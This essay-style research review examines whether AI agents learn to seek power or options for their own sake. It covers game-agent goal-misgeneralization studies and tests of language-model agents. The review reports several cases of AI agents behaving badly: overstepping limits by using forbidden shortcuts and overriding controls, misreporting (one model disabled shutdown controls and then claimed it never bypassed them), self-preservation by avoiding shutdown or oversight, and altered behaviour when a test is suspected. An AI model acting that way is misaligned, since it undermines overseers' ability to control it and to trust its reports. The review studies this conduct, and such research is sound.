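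The detour environment from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* suggests another test. An agent that has already settled on its destination should take the direct path. If it instead takes a slower route through the place with more options, it seems to place some value on the options themselves. Thorstad's Dreamland could provide a similar test. A planner with a definite task outside Dreamland would have no use for thousands of ways to count sheep, while an agent that valued having many available states might find them tempting.

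Most of these tests can still fail to distinguish a taste from a stubborn habit. An agent may keep buying spare computing time because it has always done so, and the habit might not fade until its developers retrain it. Novel situations help separate the two, because a habit of clicking "request access" should depend on a familiar button, while an agent that wants access may find an unfamiliar series of steps that leads to it. Turner's serious form, in which the system works out how to copy itself and justifies doing so, would require this kind of flexibility, but his mild form would not.

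Gwern's objection therefore succeeds against much of the mild form, where the supposed desire for power may be only a useful rule that the system sometimes applies too widely. It fails against an agent that gives up more for resources than they are worth, prefers to hold them itself, and finds new ways to get them. Experiments, including no-incentive controls on current models, are needed to find out whether such agents exist.

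### What the reward leaves open

The weakest step in Turner's argument is premise 6. Suppose training rewards an agent for reserving a computer and then finishing the job. The agent could have learned "gain resources when this task needs them" or simply "gain resources". If every training task needs them, both rules lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't favour either rule.

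Turner recognises that we cannot tell which of the two motives an agent has from its results or the steps it took, because an agent with either motive would gain the power it needs. He suggests training on signals from the model's internal activity, which might differ even when its actions do not. But if those signals are needed to tell the motives apart, the model's actions alone also cannot show whether it has learned the motive he fears.

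One reason to expect the broader rule is that an agent might write software in one task, book flights in another and analyse data in a third, but gain access to something in all three. Training then reinforces gaining access across all the tasks, while each particular goal receives only a small part of the reinforcement. The broader rule may also be simpler, since it doesn't require the agent to check whether access will help.

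But many tasks also share the need to follow instructions and work out what the job requires. A language model must identify the goal of each task to do well on varied tasks, so it may already have the ability required for the narrower rule "do what this task needs". Training would then strengthen that rule just as widely as "gain resources". The simulated agents that kept opening empty boxes benefited from a built-in reward because they had too little time to learn when the boxes would be useful. A model that can read in its instructions that a permission is useless has less need of that kind of built-in reward.

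Thorstad gives a related reason to doubt that large models will learn crude rules. A small agent that learns to collect keys for opening chests may learn little about what the keys are for, whereas a language model is trained on text about almost everything people do with keys. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of how it would act, because an agent can describe a sensible policy and still follow a conflicting tendency it has learned.

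The mix of training tasks may matter more than either argument about what is simplest to learn. If collecting extra resources wastes time or money in some tasks, the rule "gain resources" earns less reward than "gain resources when this task needs them", so training tends to favour the narrower rule. If resources almost always help, or collecting useless ones carries no penalty, the two rules earn almost the same reward and training barely favours either. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for systems whose training tasks nearly always reward gaining extra resources and rarely penalise taking too much.

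Premise 6 also includes a step from gaining resources whatever the task to gaining them for the system itself. Repetition in training does little to support this step. Attempts commonly start in a fresh environment, so a permission that an agent keeps after one attempt does not help it earn reward in the next. A model could still learn the idea of accumulating things for itself from human writing, or from long tasks in which it benefits later from what it saved earlier. An agent might also collect resources for nobody in particular, which would count as intrinsic option-seeking if it persisted but would not be enough to support Turner's conclusion.

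Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not explain how training selects between the broad and narrow rules. The two rules could both fit an agent's training behaviour, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random. Researchers can study the selection by training agents in situations where the two rules agree and then testing them where the rules differ, as they have done with game-playing agents that learned to collect keys.

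## Experiments with agents that play games

In the maze game Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but nothing for collecting the keys it needs to open them. An agent that plays well might collect keys only when it needs them, or collect every key it can find. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where either strategy works, then tested them on levels where collecting every key wastes time (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

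Their experiments were the first direct demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in conditions that differ from its training but pursues the wrong goal. This is a proxy goal, something that coincided with reward in training but did not earn it. For example, an agent that walks straight to the wrong place in an unfamiliar maze still has its skill but has learned a proxy goal, whereas one that gets stuck against a wall has lost its skill.

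### Collecting keys after they stop being useful

An agent in Keys and Chests picks up any key it walks over. When it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

On the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

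Even when an agent eventually opened every chest, the detours cost it something, because later rewards counted for less. In these experiments a reward lost 0.1 percent of its value with each step of delay, so a chest opened after a detour of 100 steps was worth

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

of what it would have been worth immediately. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour without counting the surplus keys, so it is unclear how much reward the agents typically gave up.

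Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became the goal partly because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests and was still correlated with reward in training. An agent has to pick up a key before each reward, and sometimes runs out of time before using one. Chests were also so plentiful that an agent looking only for keys would keep coming across them. They compare this with evolution, citing the simulations in which Singh and colleagues found that a limited learner can do better when it is rewarded for a useful step.

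The result supports one part of Turner's argument, that training can turn a useful means into an end, because the agents kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. It does not show that they had a general preference for options. Once an agent has enough keys for all the remaining chests, another key gives it no new option, so an agent that valued options would have had no reason to pick it up. The agents seem to have come to value the keys themselves. To find a general preference for options, researchers would have to test, for example, whether the same agents also preferred junctions to dead ends or collected unfamiliar tools that opened new areas.

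The agents also had no chance to learn that the extra keys were useless, because their training had ended before the test. A habit of gathering keys first and opening chests later would have produced much the same behaviour. If the agents had kept training on the test levels and still collected every key, the case for calling their motivation intrinsic would be stronger.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish goals from simpler routines. They calculate how likely a path would be from an agent heading for some goal, and from a "device" following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. In a small grid, they compared a path that led efficiently to the wrong place with one that mostly wandered at random. Their method gave a probability above 99.9 percent that the efficient path came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7 percent for the wandering one. However, they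 generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents, and their devices could react only to the square directly ahead. The method could therefore misclassify a more elaborate habit, such as walking to the nearest visible key, as a goal.

### What a few different levels changed

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

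They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000 training levels) greatly reduced the error, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the error further.

In another experiment, variety was much less effective. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese in a random place within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. The habit probably persisted because going to the corner still brought the agents close to the cheese and added only a few steps, whereas an agent in CoinRun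 that ran past the coin could lose the whole reward.

The CoinRun agents' policy and critic also learned different proxy goals. The policy learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall at the end of a level. The critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that an agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agents kept moving right and went through it all 114 times they reached it.

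This makes it harder to look for a preference for options inside a trained agent. A critic might assign no value to spare keys that the policy still collects, or overrate spare keys that the policy does not collect, so researchers would have to check both the critic and the policy. Training without a critic, as GRPO does, would not necessarily prevent the habit of collecting spare keys either, since a policy can learn a proxy that a critic does not share.

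### Whether variety would remove a habit of keeping options

In CoinRun, 2,000 unusual levels out of 100,000 largely corrected a mistaken goal. A modest number of tasks in which extra options are harmful might similarly correct an AI system's habit of collecting them. This is encouraging because developers train current AI systems on far more varied tasks than a single video game, and in some of those tasks, gathering extra resources wastes time or money.

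But moving right is useful in few tasks, so almost any change to the game shows that it is a mistake, while keeping options open is useful in most games and jobs. Adding more tasks may therefore strengthen the habit of keeping options open, because many of them will reward it too. And when the habit is a mistake, the loss is often small, as with a short detour for a spare key.

The number of different tasks therefore matters less than whether acquiring unnecessary options lowers the agent's reward in enough of them. The agent must also be able to tell those tasks from the rest. In Keys and Chests, it would have to compare the number of keys it had with the number of chests left.

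Langosco and colleagues did not test whether more varied training levels would stop agents from collecting surplus keys. Researchers could test this by making 2 percent of the training levels rich in keys. If that much variety largely corrected the CoinRun error but left the key habit intact, it would suggest that habits of gathering useful things are harder to remove. Researchers could then penalize the agents for each surplus key and measure how large the penalty must be before they stop collecting them.

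Choosing training levels more carefully might help agents learn the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods using different mixtures of maze levels, including levels where the proxy goal and the true goal lead to different places. Agents that failed to reach the true goal on those levels generally still reached the proxy, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skill. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Minimax regret training tries to make the largest gap as small as possible, so it should work best against proxies that sometimes lose the agent a lot of reward. It might do little to stop an agent from collecting a spare key that takes only a few extra steps, because the gap is small.

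Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when agents learn one goal after another. Their agents searched mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on only one such goal, and others went on to train on a second. For the main analysis, Brown and Young put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

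The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. But in a similar experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. It is therefore hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will adopt as its goal.

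Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. In the main analysis, each training maze contained only the current goal, so an agent that still liked crosses was not penalized for it while learning to find rings. A preference for options that a model learned early could survive later training in the same way, if the later tasks never penalized it. Agents trained on more varied features also pursued more kinds of objects, which suggests that varied training can add goals as well as correct them.

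Another result fits the idea that training strengthens whatever many tasks have in common, such as gaining access or following instructions. When both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. However, these agents learned about colours and shapes, not about ways of keeping options open.

In all of these experiments, the reward was correct. An AI system could also pursue a means as an end because developers, or another AI system, mistook the means for what people ultimately want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching what she chooses. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables or want to be healthy. The paper shows with a simple example that an agent can produce very bad outcomes when its learned reward treats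 such intermediate goals as final ones. People often choose to keep their options open, so a reward function learned from their choices could directly reward an agent for having options, and the agent would then seek them for that reason alone.

### A language model and a useless key

Language models learn associations from human writing, so they may be drawn to a key in a game that has never rewarded them for getting one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

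When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. As a control, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, so the model had no incentive to collect it. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of about 100 runs. Some of those keys may have been on its way to the goal, but 75 percent of the steps that did not bring the model closer to the goal led towards the key.

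In a third version, the grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. If the key had no effect on its choice, the model would have taken that path about half the time, barring some other bias toward the path. The key also seems to have slightly distracted the model, which reached the goal in 71.4 percent of these runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grid without a key.

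The two results suggest a weak attraction. The model usually took the key when doing so had no drawback, and usually left it when it wasn't needed and the layout didn't favour taking it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make this a habit copied from human writing rather than a preference for having options. They could test this by giving the key an invented name and explaining that the object opens doors. The attraction should persist if the model valued being able to open doors, and disappear if it was responding to the word "key".

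### People and language models in a game of discovery

Other researchers have used games to measure how much people and machines favour actions that open up further possibilities. In Little Alchemy 2, players begin with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

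Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed more than four million attempts to combine elements by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help make. For example, life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while life and space make an alien, which leads to only one. Players do not know these numbers, so the researchers estimated how promising each combination would seem, using neural networks that had learned word meanings and parts of the game.

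To see what influenced players, Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in predicting the choice, and uncertainty, meaning a preference for elements the player had not used much, had a weight of 0.22. Players also tended to use an empowering element as soon as they made it, and were more likely to keep playing after discovering one.

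Much of this preference probably came from players choosing combinations that were likely to work, since a failed combination opens no new possibilities. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones, the weight on empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the game's actual combinations instead of the estimates, so the two weights are not strictly comparable, but players still seem to have had some preference for elements that led to more.

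Brändle and colleagues call this an intrinsic motivation, because people played for hours without being paid. However, someone can play a game for its own sake and still seek options within it only as a means to an end. The aim of Little Alchemy 2 is to discover elements, and empowering elements help players do that. A computer program that chose combinations by their true empowerment discovered more elements than the human players did, while a program guided by uncertainty did only slightly better than chance. We would therefore expect anyone who wanted to do well at the game to give empowerment a high weight, so that weight is not evidence of an intrinsic drive for options.

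A second experiment supports the idea that people were using what they knew. Ninety-seven people played a simplified version of the game, and 98 played a version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 in the ordinary version and −0.05 in the scrambled version, where people discovered 28 elements on average instead of 89. But people who loved options for their own sake would also have behaved this way, because they couldn't tell which elements would provide options in the scrambled version.

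The last move of the game would be more revealing. If players know they can make only one more element, a human and an alien each add one to their total, and the 83 elements that a human could lead to no longer matter. Players who value options only as a means should then have no reason to prefer the human, unless they find people more interesting than aliens.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave the same game to five language models. Each model had 500 attempts and could see the rules, its elements and the results so far. On average, OpenAI's o1 discovered 177 elements, DeepSeek-R1 85 and GPT-4o 35, while two versions of Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9. People averaged 42 within their first 500 attempts, but 90 percent of them stopped before 500, so the comparison favours the models.

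Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment, but o1 gave it more weight than people did. Since the prompt asked the models to discover new elements, this again shows that o1 was good at using options to reach a goal, not that it wanted options for their own sake.

The difference between GPT-4o and o1 may not be due to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it gave empowerment less weight than people did, even though it discovered twice as many elements as they did. The models also differ in many other ways, and better planning would be enough to explain o1's result.

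A low weight does not show indifference to options either. Pan and colleagues found that, in the larger Llama model, information about how often an element had been used was strongest in layer 2 of the network, while information about empowerment was strongest in layer 72. The model's choice was most closely linked to activity in layer 1, so Pan and colleagues suggest that the choice was determined before the model had computed which elements would open up the most options. When they switched off the feature most closely linked to empowerment, the model gave empowerment even less weight. The model therefore had some of the relevant information but made little use of it. Explicit advice about strategy raised GPT-4o's average from 35 elements to only 43, a difference that could have been due to chance.

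Those models are now far behind the best available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a different game. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions to make and then guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. A correct guess produced the potion, and a wrong one produced an empty flask. The researchers compared the models with 175 people, who were not paid extra for learning recipes and did not know there would be a test at the end.

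This comes closer to a no-incentive control, because a player who can already make one potion gains only more options by learning to make the others. A player who knows one recipe can reliably produce two results, a potion or an empty flask, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. A player who knows all six recipes can produce seven results, which gives log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits.

People gradually explored and learned to make a variety of potions. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like the students in the original experiment made little difference. The conclusions also held for GPT-5.4 when it played the same on-screen version as the people.

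A model that repeats one successful recipe passes up options it could have gained with little loss, so the result is evidence against a strong, general preference for having options in these models. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference, because a player has to fail several times before learning a new recipe, and a model that treats each empty flask as a mistake may avoid trying. People's behaviour is not clear evidence of a preference for options either, since curiosity or boredom could also make them try new potions.

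### Open worlds and agents built to seek control

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents trained by reinforcement learning in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, find food and avoid being killed. The analysis included 24 adults and 26 children, who played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers explained the controls but gave the participants no goal and showed them no score.

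The researchers also trained three kinds of agent. One earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, another for visiting a wide range of situations, and the third for staying healthy and for achievements such as making a new tool. None earned a reward for empowerment itself.

People who explored more successfully also had higher empowerment, but this doesn't show that a desire for control drove them. The agent rewarded for achievements and health reached about the same empowerment as the agent rewarded for finding unfamiliar situations, and both had higher empowerment than the children. An agent can therefore gain a lot of control by pursuing goals that require it.

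Even this agent is an imperfect comparison, because the achievements in Crafter include every meaningful change a player can make, so rewarding them partly rewards gaining control. A better comparison would be an agent rewarded for one distant goal, such as finding a diamond, with tools useful only for reaching it.

The way Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment also contributes to the correlation. They added up the control a player had in every situation encountered so far, counting only effects the player had experienced. This total tends to grow as players visit more situations and try more actions, whatever they want. It is a good measure of how much influence a player has discovered, but it cannot show whether the player was seeking it.

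We can see what a drive for control does by building one into an agent. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) created a small world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava, and gave agents different rewards for exploring it. An agent rewarded for learning how the world worked explored the most but often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started. A more sophisticated version of this agent explored the corner room where it began but never got through the narrow exit to the rest of the world.

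These agents stayed put because ice and lava reduced their control and they gained too little by leaving a safe place. The simpler agent measured empowerment only one step ahead, so a large open area far away did not make its starting position look worse. If it had looked further ahead, it might have crossed the danger to reach a place with more possibilities. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the reward for learning to the reward for empowerment, the simpler agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice after learning how unpredictable it was.

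An agent that values options for their own sake could therefore be cautious instead of acquisitive. It might avoid any step that could reduce its present options, which is harder to notice than collecting every key. Researchers would miss this caution if they only counted the resources an agent gathers, so they would also need tasks that the agent can finish only by giving up options.

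## Tests of whether language-model agents take options they do not need

Researchers usually test language-model agents for option-seeking by giving them an ordinary job, leaving extra access or resources within reach, and recording what they take. Extra access often helps with the job, so the most informative tests include a no-incentive control, in which the extras are useless.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

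Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated work computer. The tasks included submitting the computing job before its deadline, keeping a cloud service from running out of credit, continuing a software rollout during maintenance, and finishing an analysis before its machine shut down for good. Documents on the computer set out an official procedure for each task, but the agent could also find a shortcut. In the cloud-credit task, it could cut back its own team's services and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

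Each job came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the results don't depend on the agent's account of what it did. The agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The counts below are calculated from the differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

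| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes, nothing carries over afterwards | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Agents used the shortcut most when the official procedure could not succeed, at a rate 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary forbidden version. Even then, they left the shortcut alone in 173 of 210 runs, although this meant failing the job. Agents that did use it usually tried the official procedure first and switched when it stalled, as we would expect if they were treating the shortcut as a means of finishing the job. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. Adding that nothing would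 carry over afterwards also made no difference, although it might have prompted an agent that valued its own continuation to use the shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases (66.3 percent), at rates of 17.3 and 16.7 percent respectively. Kimi K2.6 came next at 6.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. All ten models presumably learned partly from reward, so learning from reward does not by itself make this behaviour common.

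The kind of shortcut mattered as well. The cloud-credit job produced 37 cases in 240 runs. Two jobs with shortcuts that look more like gaining power for oneself produced 4 and 2 cases in the same number of runs. In the first, agents used the account with higher privileges. In the second, they could leave hidden notes for their own later sessions, but one of the 2 cases was an agent interfering with the support software.

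In some follow-up runs of the rollout job, Gemini 3 Flash overrode the maintenance controls, finished the rollout and then switched the override off. This is modest evidence that the agent had no further interest in the control, since an agent that valued control for its own sake would have had a reason to keep it. The evidence is only modest because switching the override off also made the agent's work look more proper than it was.

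### When the shortcut was useless

The two versions that permitted the shortcut come closest to a test of intrinsic option-seeking. Agents used the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs (8.1 percent) when it was useful and in 1 of 210 (0.5 percent) when it was useless. They had a fair chance to learn which version they were in. In the cloud-credit job, for example, they could read in the policy document when a transfer was irrelevant to success.

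If usefulness made no difference, each of the 18 cases would have been equally likely to come from either version, and a split of 17 to 1 or more towards the useful shortcut would happen about once in 14,000 times. That figure assumes every run was independent, so it overstates the evidence if one model used the same shortcut in all three attempts at a job. But there would have to be a great deal of such repetition for chance to be a plausible explanation of the split.

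Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not break these two versions down by model, but there was only one case of a useless shortcut, so nine of the ten models had none. Each model had just 21 runs, and a model that took useless options 13 percent of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of taking none. Across all ten models, the result is compatible with an average rate of up to about 2.6 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong and widespread habit of taking useless access in these jobs, but it could easily have missed an occasional habit, or a moderate one in a single model. Developers have also released stronger models since.

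The picture experiment, in which people took the free route in 66 percent of trials, could detect a weaker preference than the test that produced the 0.5 percent. People had to take one of two routes, so even a faint preference could decide which one they took. Agents could ignore the useless shortcut by doing nothing, and using it took extra steps. In the grid game, too, the small language model usually left a useless key alone unless taking it required no extra steps. A test would be better at detecting a mild preference if it made agents choose between two equally easy ways of working, one of which left them with more access.

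Permission may also have been unclear, even in runs labeled as permitting the shortcut. In one such run, a colleague's note on the computer still described the shutdown controls as outside the approved procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the controls, reversed this decision, and then reported that it had never bypassed them. Mixed messages like this could have discouraged agents from taking the shortcut in both versions, which would make a preference for options harder to detect.

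Gwern suggests that a sensible agent keeps a little in reserve. An agent that habitually takes access just in case should sometimes take access that looks useless, because the policy document might be wrong or the job might change. These agents hardly ever did, so either they had little of this caution or they believed what they read about the job.

### More access than the minimum

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) studied agents with much wider powers. The researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for anything an agent took beyond the least it needed. Each agent worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, such as creating a user who could read the system's logs but not change them. Each model completed the sequence ten times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. In one condition, agents were warned that they would be terminated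 if they passed too few tests. In another, they were told that the researchers would review their work for shortcuts. The other two conditions gave agents both messages or neither.

Another language model reviewed the agents' commands and stated reasoning. It flagged 51 tasks in which an agent had gained unnecessary privileges, gathered resources, made itself harder to shut down, changed the system without authorisation or hidden what it was doing. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these judgements, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The corrected rates were 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.54 percent for GPT-5.2, 1.03 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1 percent for the other four models. Gemini's higher rate was partly due to confusion. After finishing a task, it sometimes guessed what the next one required from its name and started before receiving instructions.

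Precaution could explain some of the rest. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which extra power would help but was not necessary, so the experiment has no equivalent of the useless shortcut. They count it as power-seeking when an agent gives itself lasting access to the computer while changing the remote login settings. A human administrator might do the same in case a mistake locked them out. The agents could also see the names of all the remaining tasks, which gave them another reason to keep any access they had gained.

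That second reason no longer applies after the tenth and last task. Every run used the same tasks in the same order, so researchers could compare how often agents gave up their extra access at that point with how often they did so after earlier tasks.

Agents went beyond the minimum more often in tasks that took longer. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of tasks that took five or fewer. We would expect this if agents seek more power when they are stuck. But a long task also gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag, and Azarm and colleagues think Gemini's growing confusion may explain its part of the pattern. The warning about termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1 percent with the warning alone and 2 percent with neither notice.

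The low rates are weaker evidence about small excesses, because the researchers tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. That suits a search for dangerous behaviour, but it excludes much of the mild power-seeking that Turner predicted. The judge can detect blatant cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told an agent to gain power. Measuring the mild form would require counting every unnecessary privilege, however ordinary, and testing whether agents use fewer of them when the task plainly rewards restraint.

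### Why an agent might take too much

Unclear instructions explain part of what these experiments found. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the policy vague, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 14. In a follow-up, they tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced most of the cases, again with the official procedure blocked. The agents used a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report problems rather than break the rules cut this to 4 of 18. Stating the specific rule in the prompt had the same effect, as did giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck.

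Not all of the remaining cases were misunderstandings. In one, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged that transferring credits was outside the normal procedure and then transferred them anyway. It evidently gave more weight to preventing a service interruption than to following the rule. This is a worrying way to treat a rule, but the agent still had a purpose for transferring the credits.

Confusion about authority can look like resistance to control. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent agents a security alert with a valid code, telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers had no way to send it a more official message mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and asked for better proof. These agents may have been trying to protect the job from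 an impostor. Sending the alert through a channel they had reason to trust would show whether they accept a genuine order to stop.

Role-play is another possible explanation, since a model may imitate the autonomous AIs it has read about in fiction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite work by Hopman and colleagues, who rarely found scheming in realistic settings but could greatly change how often it occurred with short prompt passages that encouraged agency. Wiedermann-Möller's team therefore avoided fictional characters and dramatic threats in the basic versions. If role-play caused the shortcuts, higher stakes should have produced more of them, but they didn't. The researchers acknowledge that a model might still be playing a role it learned in training, whatever the prompt contains. A role that the model never drops is hard to distinguish from a disposition of its own when predicting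 what it will do.

Agents that suspect a test may behave better, which would hide a taste for options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the transcripts and found 11 clear cases in which the agent recognised a possible test. It avoided the shortcut in ten of them and used it in the other. Eleven cases in 1,680 is very few, but some of the companies encrypt their models' reasoning, so the search may have missed others. Telling agents that someone was monitoring them did not reduce the number of shortcuts, which was 6 with monitoring and 4 without. Because these numbers are so small, they are only slight evidence against the idea that agents avoided shortcuts because they thought they were being watched.

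An agent that takes privileges it does not need may be copying a human habit and have no interest in power. Human administrators often work with full privileges because it saves trouble, and models learn from the guides and forum posts that administrators write. Giving the privilege an unfamiliar name could help to expose such a habit, as it could for the key in the grid game. But agents that still took the renamed privilege might only have learned a more general rule that access is worth having.

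### What models give up to avoid limits

All the experiments above test whether an agent takes something. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead tested what models would give up to avoid losing something. Eight models were told to maximise their points in a game by picking the number 1, 2 or 3, which earned that many points. Picking 3 also had a consequence for the model, such as restrictions on its capabilities, less computing power, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt gave the severity of the consequence from 0 (none) to 10. A model that aimed only to maximise points would always pick 3.

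Four of the eight models gave up points more often as the threatened restriction on their capabilities became more severe. The increase was smoothest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an even chance of giving up a point at a severity of about 5. GPT-5 also responded, but still took all three points most of the time at the highest severity. The other four models showed no clear response. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid deletion but not for any other reason.

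These choices may show that the models value keeping options, even against instructions, or the models may be protecting capabilities that could earn them points later in the game. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the second explanation by telling the models that it was the final round, when a model protecting future points should stop giving up present ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often than before, and GPT-4o became more sensitive to oversight, although oversight could no longer affect the game.

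Only GPT-5 seemed to fit the instrumental explanation, because its response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round. Even this is doubtful, because the strength of the response fell only from 0.20 to 0.16 and the final-round test had a fifth as many answers as the original. The smaller sample could easily explain the loss of significance.

A response that persists in the final round could still be instrumental, because a model that expected to help other users after the game would still have a use for its capabilities. The models also had little reason to believe that typing a digit would change their hardware, so they may have been answering as they would expect an AI in such a story to answer.

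The control at severity 0 suggests that some models were reacting to the wording of the prompt. At that severity, picking 3 carried no threat of shutdown, so a model that understood the terms and wanted to avoid shutdown would have taken the three points. The curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers about shutdown implies that it would have done so only about 10 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, at least, the mere mention of shutdown seems to explain most of its avoidance.

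The game also offered models free time to use as they pleased if they picked 2. Choosing free time is closer to acquiring options than avoiding restrictions is. Of the four models that gave up points over capability restrictions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not respond to the amount of free time, and the other two responded only weakly. The stronger response to restrictions resembles that of the players who spent clicks to stop doors from disappearing, though a wish for flexibility explained little of what those players did. But the threats and the offer differ in too many other ways to show that models, like people, care more about losing options than gaining them.

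### Tasks that models choose, and what they do without one

Because hypothetical threats are weak evidence, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model begin the task it picked. Models were more likely to pick the short version of a task over the long one when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that a model would pick such a question over a similar one without this drawback about one time in seven.

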